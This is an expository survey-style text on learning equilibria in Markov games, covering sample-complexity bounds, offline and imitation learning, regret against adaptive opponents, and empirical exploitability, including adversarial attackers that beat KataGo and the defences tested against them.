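Learning from play takes more data than querying a simulator, partly because a simulator query about step h uses one transition, while the same observation in play takes a whole episode. If the players could steer to any state at will and used each episode to learn about only one step, working backwards from the last step would take H⁴S(A+B)/ε² episodes, a factor of H more than the lower bound. In practice, some states are hard to reach, and the opponent's behaviour affects which ones come up. V-learning uses every step of every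 episode, but its value estimates are still changing while the players learn from them.

As of late 2026, no result has closed the gap between the upper and lower bounds for learning by play. In their November 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues write that the limits of this setting "remain unsettled". They don't know whether H³ is the right power of H for games or whether games need more data than single-agent problems, so either bound may improve. They conjecture that the simulator lower bound, which includes only the largest of the players' action counts, is exact up to logarithms.

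Recent upper bounds each contain either a factor of H⁵ or the product AB. In *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games* (2026), players learn separately, and the bound for a coarse correlated equilibrium is H⁵S·max A_i/ε² episodes, the same as V-learning's. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Model-Free Algorithms for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, reach H³SAB/ε² without building a model of the transitions. The bound for posterior sampling in *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* also contains AB.

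A bound that does not depend on B exists for a related problem. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) bounds how much one player loses relative to the value of the game against any opponent, even one that knows the game and chooses its policy after seeing the learner's. If the opponent played an exact best response in every episode, this loss would be the learner's share of exploitability. Reaching an average share of ε would then take about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states at each step.

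Self-play does not provide an opponent that plays an exact best response, because finding that response requires knowing the game. Even with such an opponent, the algorithm's upper bound would be further from the lower bound than V-learning's, and the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of states.

### Exploring before the rewards are known

The product AB is unavoidable when the learner explores first and sees the rewards only afterwards, as in VI-Explore and VI-Zero. The argument uses B copies of the hard single-agent problem, one for each action of the min-player. At a leaf, the min-player's action decides which copy determines the next state, and each copy has its own hidden combination.

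After exploration, the learner receives the rewards. The good state pays as before, but now the max-player also gets 1 whenever the min-player uses any action at a leaf except one particular action b. The hidden combinations are worth only 2ε, so for small ε the min-player should always choose b. The max-player then has to know the hidden combination in copy b, and finding it takes about H³SA/ε² episodes in that copy. The learner could not know which copy would matter, so it must have explored all B of them, at a cost of order

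H³SAB/ε²

episodes. If it had known the rewards from the start, it could have explored copy b alone.

The argument works even if the learner has a list of the B possible reward functions and has to prepare for only those. In the small game, the bound is 2 million episodes, compared with 10 million for the leading term of VI-Zero, the method of Liu and colleagues. Learning about each joint action is justified in this setting, and the bound differs from VI-Zero's leading term by a single factor of H.

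### Data that miss the deviations

When the learner cannot explore and has only a fixed dataset, such as records of earlier games, more data of the same kind may be useless. Suppose a game has one state and one step, and the dataset contains a million rounds in which the players always chose Top and Left and the reward was 0.5. The max-player can gain 0.5 by deviating if Bottom and Left pays 1, but nothing if it pays 0. The dataset is the same in both cases, so no method can tell from it whether Top and Left is an equilibrium.

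To settle the question, the data must also contain Bottom with Left and Top with Right. They don't need Bottom with Right, because no player can reach that pair by deviating alone. For a deterministic equilibrium with two players and four actions each, 7 of the 16 joint actions are relevant. With ten players, 31 of about a million are relevant.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a version of this condition, known as unilateral concentrability, for games in which equilibrium policies are random. However one player deviates from the equilibrium while the others keep to it, no combination of situation and joint action may be more than C times as likely as it is in the data. If a dataset contains the 7 relevant joint actions equally often, C is 7.

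Chen and Zhang note that the condition is circular, because one has to know the equilibrium to check whether the data are good enough to find it. They replace the equilibrium with a known reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. Each player then maximizes its reward minus a penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference policy divided by a number η. A smaller η keeps the players closer to the reference policy.

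For games with one step, m players and n samples, the players' total gain from deviating is at most of order

m η C e^{ηm} / n

up to a logarithmic factor. This falls like 1/n, whereas the error in most methods falls like 1/√n.

The faster rate applies to gains in the penalized game, which are smaller than gains in actual reward. Suppose two players have four actions each and the reference policy plays all four equally often. Switching to a single action carries a penalty of log 4/η, or about 1.39/η, so a player with nothing to gain in the penalized game could still gain that much in reward. Getting this gain below 0.1 requires an η of about 14, which makes e^{ηm} more than a trillion. The theorem is useful when staying near the reference policy is a goal, but it is of little use for bounding ordinary exploitability.

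### Copying experts

Data from expert play have the same weakness in an extreme form. If the experts follow an equilibrium, they have no reason to deviate, so the records may contain no deviations. Imitation learning copies the experts' choices directly instead of estimating the game.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) studies how exploitable the copies are, using two measures of quality in infinite-horizon games with discount factor γ. The value gap is the largest loss any player suffers when all the copies play together instead of the experts. The Nash gap is the largest amount any player can gain by deviating from the copies. The imitation error ε_BC is the average difference between the copy's and the expert's action probabilities in the states the experts visit, for the worst-copied player. With n players, the value gap is at most nε_BC/(1−γ)², so a small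 error guarantees a small loss of value.

No such guarantee holds for the Nash gap in general. Bergerault and colleagues show that copies with zero error are an equilibrium if the experts visit every state. If the experts leave some states unvisited, even perfect copies can have a Nash gap proportional to 1/(1−γ), the same order as the largest possible value. The same can happen when the copies visit every state exactly as often as the experts but choose different actions. In one cooperative example with three states, the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step and the copies lose 1, so a player can gain at least 1.67/(1−γ), or 16.7 when γ = 0.9, by switching to the expert policy.

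The problem remains when the experts visit every state but visit some only rarely. In a five-step example, the max-player first chooses whether to stay outside, where every reward is zero, or enter a side room, where the players play matching pennies for ±1 at each of the remaining four steps. The expert min-player mixes heads and tails evenly in the room, so the expert max-player is indifferent between entering and staying outside. The expert max-player enters in one episode out of 1,000 and also mixes evenly once inside.

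Suppose the copy of the max-player is perfect, and the copy of the min-player is perfect except that it always shows heads in the room. The imitation error, averaged over the experts' steps, is 0.0008, and the value gap is zero because the max-player still mixes evenly. But a max-player who always enters the room and shows heads wins all four rounds, so exploitability is 4. If the experts entered once in a million episodes, the imitation error would be a thousand times smaller and exploitability would still be 4. Therefore, no bound that depends only on the imitation error and the length of the game can work for all games.

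Enough expert data would reveal the mistake in the room, but the amount needed depends on how often the experts go there. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* proves that copying an equilibrium takes on the order of 1/ε² samples even when no states are rarely visited. The proof uses two slight variations on matching pennies whose equilibrium values differ by only about ε. As with the coins, telling them apart takes on the order of 1/ε² observations.

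What makes the side room dangerous is that a flaw in one player's copy completely changes the other player's best response. Bergerault and colleagues obtain a bound on the Nash gap when best responses change continuously, meaning that a small change in the other players' policies changes a player's best response only slightly. In the simplest case, every expert has a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. The best response to the copies is then still the expert policy. A deviating player goes where the experts went, and there the copies are accurate. The Nash gap is therefore at most of order

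nε_BC/(1−γ)²

which is the same as the bound on the value gap. With two players, γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.001, this is 0.2, while the largest possible gap is 20. Few competitive games satisfy the assumption, though. Neither matching pennies nor rock-paper-scissors has a dominant strategy.

Bergerault and colleagues also argue that ordinary regularization encourages best responses to change continuously. In one round of matching pennies, the best response for the player who wants to match jumps from always tails to always heads as the opponent moves from 49% to 51% heads. With a penalty like Chen and Zhang's, using η = 1 and an even mix as the reference policy, the best response moves only from 49% to 51% heads. But this smooth response is best only for a player whose payoff includes the penalty. An opponent without the penalty could still enter the side room and win every round.

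## Opponents outside self-play

Low exploitability guarantees a minimum payoff for a finished policy. If a max-player's policy falls short of the value of the game by at most ε against its worst-case opponent, it earns at least V^⋆ − ε per episode against any opponent. But some learners cannot train in private first. A trading program, for example, gains or loses money from its first episode, against opponents who follow their own policies and may change them. Such a learner needs a limit on how much payoff it gives up while learning.

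The self-play proofs do not provide a guarantee for learning against an outside opponent. In VI-ULCB, both players' policies steer play toward states where the estimates are uncertain. An outside opponent has no reason to help with exploration, and the learner may not see its actions.

### When the best reply is out of reach

If the opponent follows a fixed Markov policy, the learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem, which efficient algorithms solve. Bai and colleagues proved that the problem can become intractable when a fixed opponent's moves depend on earlier moves in the episode.

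In this game, the opponent shows a random bit at every step but the last, and the max-player decides whether to count it. The state records only whether the counted bits have an even or odd sum. The opponent has a secret set of steps. At the last step, it announces whether the bits at those steps had an even or odd sum, but it sometimes announces the opposite, say with probability 0.1. The max-player earns 1 if the announcement matches whether its own sum is even or odd.

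Counting exactly the secret steps earns 0.9 on average. Counting any other fixed set earns 0.5, because the two sums agree for exactly half of all bit strings. A nearly correct set is therefore no better than a random one. With 40 bits there are about a trillion sets. About 200 episodes of data would be enough to find the right one by checking them all, so the obstacle is computing time rather than data. Any polynomial-time method for learning best responses would also solve learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume is hard.

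This difficulty also affects the measurement of exploitability, because a challenger that trains against a history-dependent policy may fail to find a large weakness. The difficulty remains if the opponent uses a Markov policy in every episode but changes it between episodes, since the opponent can draw the bits and the announcement in advance.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, found a barrier that unlimited computing time does not remove. Their learner sees the states and its own rewards but not the opponent's actions. They first consider its external regret, the part of the weak regret that measures the learner's shortfall from the best fixed policy in hindsight:

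ExternalRegret(K) = max_μ Σ_k V_1^{μ,ν^k}(s_1) − Σ_k V_1^{μ^k,ν^k}(s_1)

The proof uses a combination lock that the opponent scrambles. Each step has two states, one on track and one off track, and the opponent decides at random in every episode which is which. The correct combination of H bits stays the same. Because of the scrambling, the states the learner passes through look like coin tosses whatever it does. Only the reward at the end is informative, and it is high only if every action was correct. The learner is in effect choosing among 2^H combinations, and its external regret is at least of order

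min{√(2^H K), K}

Reaching an average external regret of ε therefore takes about 2^H/ε² episodes. The factor 2^H is 32 for H = 5 and about a billion for H = 30, even though the game has at most two states per step, two actions for the learner and four for the opponent.

*Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that matching the best fixed Markov policy takes an intractable amount of data even if the learner sees the opponent's actions and the opponent picks from a limited number of Markov policies. If the opponent reveals its whole policy, external regret of order √K becomes possible, provided that the opponent has few policies or that the learner competes with a class of policies whose size has a small logarithm. When both the number of opponent policies and this logarithm are large, an exponential lower bound applies again. Self-play avoids these results because,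 as Tian and colleagues point out, the algorithm's designer chooses both players' policies.

### Comparing the learner with the value of the game

A more modest target is the value of the game, which the max-player could secure against any opponent if it knew the rules. Nash-value regret is the total shortfall from it:

NashRegret(K) = Σ_k [V_1^⋆(s_1) − V_1^{μ^k,ν^k}(s_1)]

This is the payoff regret from the analysis of posterior sampling under another name. It asks little of a learner whose opponent is weak.

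Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games*, introduced a stricter benchmark in February 2026. They replace V^⋆ with the value of a game in which the opponent may use, in each state, only the policies it actually used there during the K episodes:

V_h^emp(s) = max_μ min_ν Σ_{a,b} μ(a)ν(b) [r_h(s,a,b) + Σ_{s′} P_h(s′|s,a,b) V_{h+1}^emp(s′)]

where ν ranges over ν_h^1(·|s), …, ν_h^K(·|s). Restricting the opponent can only help the learner, so V^emp is at least V^⋆. The shortfall from V^emp is the empirical Nash-value regret.

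The table shows the three benchmarks for a row player in matching pennies, as average payoffs per episode. The opponent shows heads with one probability in the first half of the episodes and a different one in the second half.

| Opponent's chance of heads | Best fixed policy in hindsight | Empirical Nash value | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, then 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80%, then 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
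| 80%, then 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a fixed opponent, empirical Nash-value regret equals external regret. As the opponent's policies become more varied, its benchmark falls toward the value of the game.

### The K^{2/3} bounds

A learner that cannot see the opponent's actions cannot estimate the transition probabilities, however long it plays, because it does not know which joint action led to which next state. V-learning never needs these probabilities. But its usual settings do not work against an arbitrary opponent, because its value estimates average results from episodes in which the opponent may have played differently. Tian and colleagues therefore give more weight to recent visits, using α_t = (GH+1)/(GH+t) with a parameter G of at least 1. Up to logarithms and a term that does not grow with K, their bound on Nash-value regret is

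√(GH⁵SAK) + KH/G

With G = 1, the value used in self-play, the second term grows as fast as K and the bound is useless. A larger G reduces this term but makes the estimates noisier, which increases the first term. The two terms are equal when G = (K/SA)^{1/3}/H, which gives a bound of H²(SA)^{1/3}K^{2/3}. This bound does not depend on B, so it also covers a learner facing many opponents at once.

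Against a fixed opponent, K^{2/3} is too pessimistic, since single-agent methods achieve √K. In the February algorithm of Liu and colleagues, each state divides its visits into epochs, and each epoch is longer than the one before by a factor of 1 + η. At the end of an epoch, the learner updates the state's value estimate and restarts its bandit algorithm from scratch. Leaving out factors other than K, the empirical Nash-value regret is at most about

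ηC + √(K/η)

where C adds up how far the opponent's action probabilities are, in the states that come up, from one fixed mixture. A fixed opponent has C = 0, and η = 1/H gives a regret of order √K. If C is of order K, the best choice is η = K^{−1/3}, which gives K^{2/3} again.

The learner does not know C in advance. It tracks how far its value estimates exceed the rewards it receives, and it restarts with a smaller η when the excess is larger than the bound allows. It also runs tests for sudden changes. If the opponent's policy changes L − 1 times, the final bound is of order

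min{√K + (CK)^{1/3}, √(LK)}

For a million episodes and an opponent who changes policy three times, √(LK) is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for K^{2/3}.

### Why old estimates are costly

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues explained why methods of this kind cannot get below K^{2/3}. Their example is a two-step game with losses instead of rewards. The learner reaches the same second-step state in every episode and has only one action there. The opponent sets the loss in this state to 0 for the first K − K^{2/3} episodes and to 1 for the last K^{2/3}.

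With a million episodes, the harmless phase lasts 990,000 episodes and the harmful one 10,000. Suppose the learner averages all the losses in the state and uses the result as feedback for its first step. After j harmful episodes, the average is j/(990,000 + j), which is at most 0.01. Over the harmful phase, these estimates add up to about 50, while the learner's true loss is 10,000. In general, the estimates add up to at most K^{1/3} and the true loss is K^{2/3}, so the feedback understates the loss by about K^{2/3}, even though the learner updates the average after every visit. If the first step also offers a route with zero loss, the feedback gives the learner almost no reason to take it.

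Forgetting old data helps with this problem but creates another. Suppose the learner restarts about every W episodes. After a change in the opponent's behavior, its estimates can stay wrong for up to W episodes, at a cost of order W. But with only W observations between restarts, it cannot reliably tell apart two actions whose average losses differ by less than about 1/√W. It can therefore lose 1/√W per episode by choosing the worse one, or K/√W in total. Here are the two costs for a million episodes:

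| W | Cost of reacting late | Cost of relearning | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The costs are equal when W = K^{2/3}, and each is then K^{2/3}.

Liu and colleagues use this tradeoff to prove a lower bound for the epoch algorithm with a fixed η. For every η, there is a two-step game and an opponent that changes policy at most once for which the expected Nash-value regret is at least K^{2/3}/192. If η is at most K^{−1/3}, no epoch lasts longer than 4K^{2/3} visits, and the proof uses an action that is worse than the others by only 1/(48K^{1/3}), a gap too small to detect between restarts. If η is larger, the opponent switches to a harmful policy during a long epoch, and no information about the switch reaches the first step until the epoch ends.

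The constant is so small that K^{2/3}/192 exceeds √K only after about 50 trillion episodes. The theorem shows that no fixed rate of forgetting is good enough in general, but it does not cover the full February algorithm, which varies η and limits the loss from a single change to order √K.

### Reaching √K

The November algorithm avoids the problem by not averaging old losses into a single estimate for each state. It starts with a long list of candidate tables, each giving a predicted future loss for every state. These predictions never change, so they cannot become outdated. The learner changes only the weight it gives to each candidate and the policy that goes with it.

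After each episode, the learner compares a candidate's prediction for a state with the loss at that step plus the candidate's prediction for the next state. If the sum is higher, the prediction was too optimistic and the candidate loses weight. The candidate that matches the equilibrium values is safe in this test. If the learner follows the equilibrium policy, from the second step on the sum is on average no higher than the prediction, whatever the opponent does.

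In each state, the learner mixes the candidates' policies, using weights that can differ from state to state. It may therefore choose an action because one candidate predicts a low loss in the next state, and then rely there on another candidate that predicts a higher loss. Always relying on the candidate with the lowest prediction in each state would prevent this inconsistency, but that candidate may have a tiny overall weight, which would make learning from it very noisy. Before every episode, the algorithm chooses the mixing weights that minimize the sum of the inconsistency and the noise under the worst transition probabilities an opponent could cause.

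In a simplified version where the learner sees more feedback, this sum is at most 2Sλ per episode, where λ is the learning rate. Finding the right candidate and policy costs about S²/λ over the whole run. The two costs balance when λ is about √(S/K), and both are then proportional to √K. The full theorem bounds the empirical Nash-value regret by

H^{3/2}S√(AK)

up to logarithms and with high probability, whatever the opponent does. S here counts the states at all steps together, which makes 50 in the small game. For an average shortfall of 0.1 in that game, again without constants and logarithms, this takes 125 million episodes, compared with 625 million for the bound of Tian and colleagues. For a shortfall of 0.01, the numbers are 12.5 billion and 625 billion. The dependence on K and A is optimal, but a gap of √(HS) remains between the upper and lower bounds.

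The algorithm takes exponential time because of its list of candidates, which contains about 10²⁵⁴ tables for a million episodes of the small game. Liu and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve the same rate.

### Opponents who react to the learner's past

An opponent may also respond to how the learner played in earlier episodes, which makes external regret a misleading measure. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, cooperate throughout and average a reward of 0.6 per round. Their external regret still grows linearly, because defecting against the other player's recorded moves would have earned a higher reward in every round. But a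 player who actually kept defecting would have faced defection in every round after the first, and mutual defection earns only 0.2 per round.

Policy regret corrects for this by asking what the opponent would have done if the learner had used another policy from the start. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, write f_k(μ^1, …, μ^k) for the opponent's policy in episode k and define

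PolicyRegret(K) = max_μ Σ_k [V_1^{μ,f_k(μ,…,μ)}(s_1) − V_1^{μ^k,f_k(μ^1,…,μ^k)}(s_1)]

If the opponent always plays a best response to the learner's current policy, this equals Nash-value regret.

In general, little can be guaranteed without restricting the opponent. An opponent with unlimited memory can penalize the learner forever for its first policy, so policy regret grows linearly. If the opponent remembers only the last m policies but can change how it responds over time, the lower bound is exponential in H. Even if how it responds is fixed, the learner may have to try every policy, because the opponent's response to one policy need not reveal anything about its response to another. In the small game, the learner has 4⁵⁰ (about 10³⁰) deterministic Markov policies.

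Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent is consistent, which means that if two sequences of learner policies agree in some state at some step, the opponent's responses agree there too. The learner then has to estimate only one response for each combination of step, state and the learner's own action, or 200 responses in the small game. For m = 1, where the opponent responds only to the current policy, the policy regret is of order √(H⁵SA²BK) for large K.

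When the opponent has a longer memory, each change of policy sets the learner back, because the opponent's response takes m − 1 episodes to settle. The learner therefore plays each policy for a block of episodes and ignores the first m − 1 of them. Its stage lengths are like those Qiao and Wang use to limit policy updates in self-play. The bound is still of order √K, but it also grows like 1/√d, where d is the smallest positive probability with which a policy reaches any state and action. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that some such dependence is necessary but could not prove it.

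*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √K rate to games in which the players do not see the full state. The result assumes that the opponent's response changes smoothly with the learner's policy and that short sequences of observations reveal enough about the hidden state. The learner keeps its policies for up to 2, then 4, then 8 episodes, and so on, but drops a policy sooner if the data contradict the model it is based on. A lower bound matches the regret's growth with K and with the complexity of the model class.

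In games with more than one step, a best responder generally violates consistency, a condition that Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue is natural for an opponent who pursues its own interests. The best responder steers play toward later states where the learner plays badly, so its first move depends on the learner's policy at later steps, even if the learner's first move stays the same. Arora's smoothness condition also excludes exact best responders in matching pennies, because their reply changes abruptly. Guarantees that assume either condition therefore do not cover the opponent that defines exploitability, whereas the bounds on Nash-value regret do.

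## Exploitability measured in experiments

The theorems bound exploitability in advance from the size of the game and the number of episodes. An experimenter can also measure it after training by working out how much a best responder would gain against the learned policies.

### Solving for the best response

In a small Markov game, the backward calculation gives the exact exploitability. The experimenter runs it twice, once for each player's best response to the other's frozen policy, and subtracts one value from the other. With S = 10, A = B = 4 and H = 5, each run takes 5 × 10 × 16 × 10 = 8,000 multiplications. With 1,000 states it takes 80 million, which an ordinary computer still does quickly. The calculation uses the true transition probabilities, which the experimenter knows but the learner doesn't.

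Hidden information makes the best response harder to compute, because the responder must act the same way in all the situations it cannot tell apart. Suppose an opponent in a simple card game is equally likely to hold a good or a bad card, and always bets with the good card but bets a third of the time with the bad one. After a bet, the card is good with probability 3/4. If calling wins 2 against a bad card and loses 1 against a good one, it earns −0.25 on average, so the best response is to fold. If the opponent bet two thirds of the time with the bad card, the card would be good with probability 0.6 after a bet, and calling would earn 0.2 on average. The calculation therefore has to go through the whole tree of possible games to track how likely the frozen policy is to produce each hidden situation.

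Fan and Farina do this for three games of moderate size. Two are versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex, both on a 3×3 board, in which players cannot see each other's marks. The third is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The games have between 23 and 52 million information sets, which are groups of situations that look the same to the player who has to move. Hidden tic-tac-toe has 27 billion states, more than a thousand per information set. Fan and Farina chose the largest versions of Hex and Liar's Dice on which they could run the exact calculation.

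### Exploring what no opponent would allow

In 2021, Loftin and colleagues used exact exploitability to show that VI-ULCB can waste most of its episodes. In their test game, the max-player first picks one of many tasks. It can win only one of them, the target. In the others, the decoys, the min-player can end the game at once with a draw, so solving a decoy gains nothing against a sensible opponent. Each task is a 20×20 grid in which the player has to go right 19 times in a row, which happens about once in half a million attempts if it chooses left or right at random.

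VI-ULCB still tries to solve the decoys. Until the players solve a decoy, the upper bound on its value is a win for the max-player and the lower bound is a win for the min-player. Both players are optimistic, so the min-player lets the max-player enter and they explore the decoy together.

Loftin and colleagues' alternative, Strategic ULCB, explores with different policies from the ones it returns. In each state, it solves the upper and lower matrices as two zero-sum games. The max-player explores with its equilibrium strategy for the upper matrix, and the min-player explores with its equilibrium strategy for the lower one. The algorithm returns the max-player's equilibrium strategy for the lower matrix and the min-player's for the upper.

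The earlier game with rows Top and Bottom and columns Left and Right shows why this works. Solving the two matrices separately gave a bracket from 0.4 to 0.5, but the players chose Bottom and Right, which has an exploitability of 0.5. Strategic ULCB also explores Bottom and Right, but its final policies are Top and Left. A best responder to Left earns 0.5 and a best responder to Top holds the max-player to 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.1, the width of the bracket. In the decoy game, the min-player can end a decoy, which caps the decoy's upper value at a draw. The target's upper value is still a win, so the max-player explores the target.

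The experiments used 10, 30 and 50 decoys. VI-ULCB and optimistic Nash Q-learning both needed roughly proportionally more samples to reach zero exploitability as the number of decoys grew. The strategic versions of both algorithms took only slightly longer with more decoys, and with 50 decoys they still did better than the optimistic versions with 10. Loftin and colleagues also gave the optimistic algorithms cautious final policies, so the difference comes from exploration. Strategic ULCB was also faster in random game trees without deliberate decoys, though by a smaller margin.

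These results agree only partly with the theory. Going from 10 to 50 decoys multiplies the number of states, S, by about 4.6, and the number of samples the optimistic learners needed grew about as fast. This matches one of the two factors of S in VI-ULCB's bound. The other comes from the bonus, which the experiments set to zero. The number of samples the strategic learners needed hardly grew with S. This is possible because the bounds describe the worst game of a given size, and most states in the decoy game don't matter.

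The experiments also cannot test the predicted 1/√K decline in exploitability. Loftin and colleagues prove a regret bound for Strategic ULCB that grows like √K, as VI-ULCB's does, but the 1/√K rate comes from averaging out randomness, and the transitions in their test games are deterministic. One visit to a joint action therefore reveals everything about it, and exploitability reaches zero after a finite number of episodes. A direct test would need a game with random transitions and a plot of exploitability against K on log-log axes, where the points should fall on a line with slope −1/2.

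### Noise from the opponent's dice

Methods for larger games keep no visit counts. Many rely on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which plays a batch of games with a neural network and then raises the probability of actions that did better than expected. PPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the average value of the player's options in that situation. Fan and Farina found that the standard estimate, generalized advantage estimation, is needlessly noisy when an equilibrium involves random play.

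In matching pennies, suppose the row player shows heads and the column player, who cannot see this, chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The true advantage of heads is zero, but the standard estimate, when set to follow each game to its end, equals the game's result, +1 or −1. Its average squared error is therefore 1, even if the network's value estimates are perfect. This noise would fade if the policies became deterministic, as they usually do when a single agent learns, but they stay random at this equilibrium.

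Fan and Farina's estimate uses a second network, which sees all the hidden information during training, to subtract the value of the column player's particular choice. If that network is exact, the error is zero. In this example, their estimate is better than the standard one as long as the second network's errors stay below 1/4.

They put the estimate into a version of PPO called VRPO and compared it with four other policy-gradient methods in the three games. Each method trained for 2,000 rounds of 2,048 games, or about 4.1 million games, with five random seeds. VRPO's exploitability was more than 15% lower than every other method's in all three games, and it needed about 5% more computation. The percentage reduction is the same whether exploitability is the sum or the average of the players' gains. The comparison ranks the methods after only one amount of training, and no theorem predicts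 how fast a neural network trained this way approaches equilibrium.

In games too large for the exact calculation, Fan and Farina test VRPO in matches against other programs. VRPO beat PerfectDou, the previous best program for the Chinese card game Dou Dizhu, by 0.152 points per game. In two-player no-limit poker, it beat the program Slumbot by 33 ± 19 milliblinds per hand over a million hands. These matches do not measure exploitability, for the same reason that win rates in Littman's soccer did not.

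### A perfect opponent is not a best responder

Some games have too many positions to store in a table, but special programs can still solve them. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, used two such games, Connect Four (about 10¹² positions) and 7×7 Hex (about 10²²). A perfect solver gives the true value of any position, so one can check a learned policy move by move.

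Boige and colleagues tested a method close to the backward calculation in the theorems, with a neural network in place of the table. The program plays against itself, choosing the move that looks best 70% of the time and a random one otherwise. It then trains the network to predict, for each position, the best value reachable in one move. Because the rules are known, the method doesn't need to estimate transition probabilities or use bonuses. They compared it with AlphaZero, which also trains by self-play but chooses its moves with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that looks ahead along promising lines of play.

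The simple method learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, and none of its 20 training runs per game diverged. In matches scored from −1 to 1, it lost narrowly to the strongest AlphaZero version in Connect Four (−0.09 ± 0.04) and beat it in Hex (0.38 ± 0.09). It used at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, compared with 512 for AlphaZero.

Boige and colleagues also played each program against the perfect solver and counted the games in which it got a worse result than the opening position allowed. A perfect solver plays an equilibrium policy ν^⋆. The program's loss against it, V^⋆ − V^{μ,ν^⋆}, is at most the program's exploitability, which is its loss against a best responder, V^⋆ − V^{μ,†}, and can be much smaller. The solver does not select moves based on which positions this particular program misplays, and in theoretically lost positions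 the Hex solver moves arbitrarily. A program that rarely makes mistakes against a perfect opponent may therefore still have a weakness that a specialized opponent could use in every game.

### Training an attacker

In still larger games, such as Go on the full board, the usual way to look for such a weakness is to freeze the policy and train an attacker against it. For any attackers μ̂ and ν̂,

V^{μ̂,ν} − V^{μ,ν̂} ≤ V^{†,ν} − V^{μ,†} = Expl(μ,ν)

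because no attacker can do better than a best response. The left side is what the two attackers win, and the experimenter estimates it by playing games. The result is a lower bound on exploitability. If the attackers win a lot, the policies are certainly exploitable, but if they win little, the reason may be that the attackers are weak.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with tree search. Their attacker could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It trained as follows:

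1. The attacker starts from a random network, which encourages it to look for KataGo's weaknesses instead of simply becoming better at Go.
2. It plays games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves.
3. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It begins with an early, weak version of KataGo. Whenever it wins often enough, it moves on to a later version or one that searches more.

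The first attacker trained for 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker.

The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring, a threat KataGo fails to detect. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. It also won 95.7% of 1,052 games when the patched KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched version, the attacker won 97% of games at 4,096 positions per move and 72% at 10 million.

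The attackers beat KataGo but play poorly and lose to human amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, so the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

If the programs take each colour equally often and a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the value of the game is 0. An attacker that wins 97% of its games against KataGo scores 0.94 on average, so KataGo's policy scores at least 0.94 less than an equilibrium policy in the worst case, out of a maximum difference of 1. Adding the gains available to each player, the exploitability of two copies of KataGo is at least 1.88 out of 2.

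*Approximate exploitability* describes a similar learned attacker. According to Wang and colleagues, the attacker won 90% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that played without search, and 65% when the replica searched 800 positions per move.

### Defending KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began using handwritten positions that contained the dangerous ring to start a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%. The updated program no longer lost to the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against the updated program and tested two defences of their own. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a transformer.

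The table shows some of their results alongside earlier ones. The attacker always searched 600 positions per move. Its training compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from.

| Victim | Attacker's training, relative to the victim's | Positions the victim searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
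| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer version | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attackers used new variants of the ring, with differences that matter little to a human player. The one that won 91% of its games instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, then relied on the rule against repeating a position, which forbade KataGo from recapturing.

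The figure of 467% for the transformer is misleading, because the transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training and the attacker's total includes the 2,223 GPU-days already used to train the original attacker, from which it started. The additional training took about 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training. The result shows that the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

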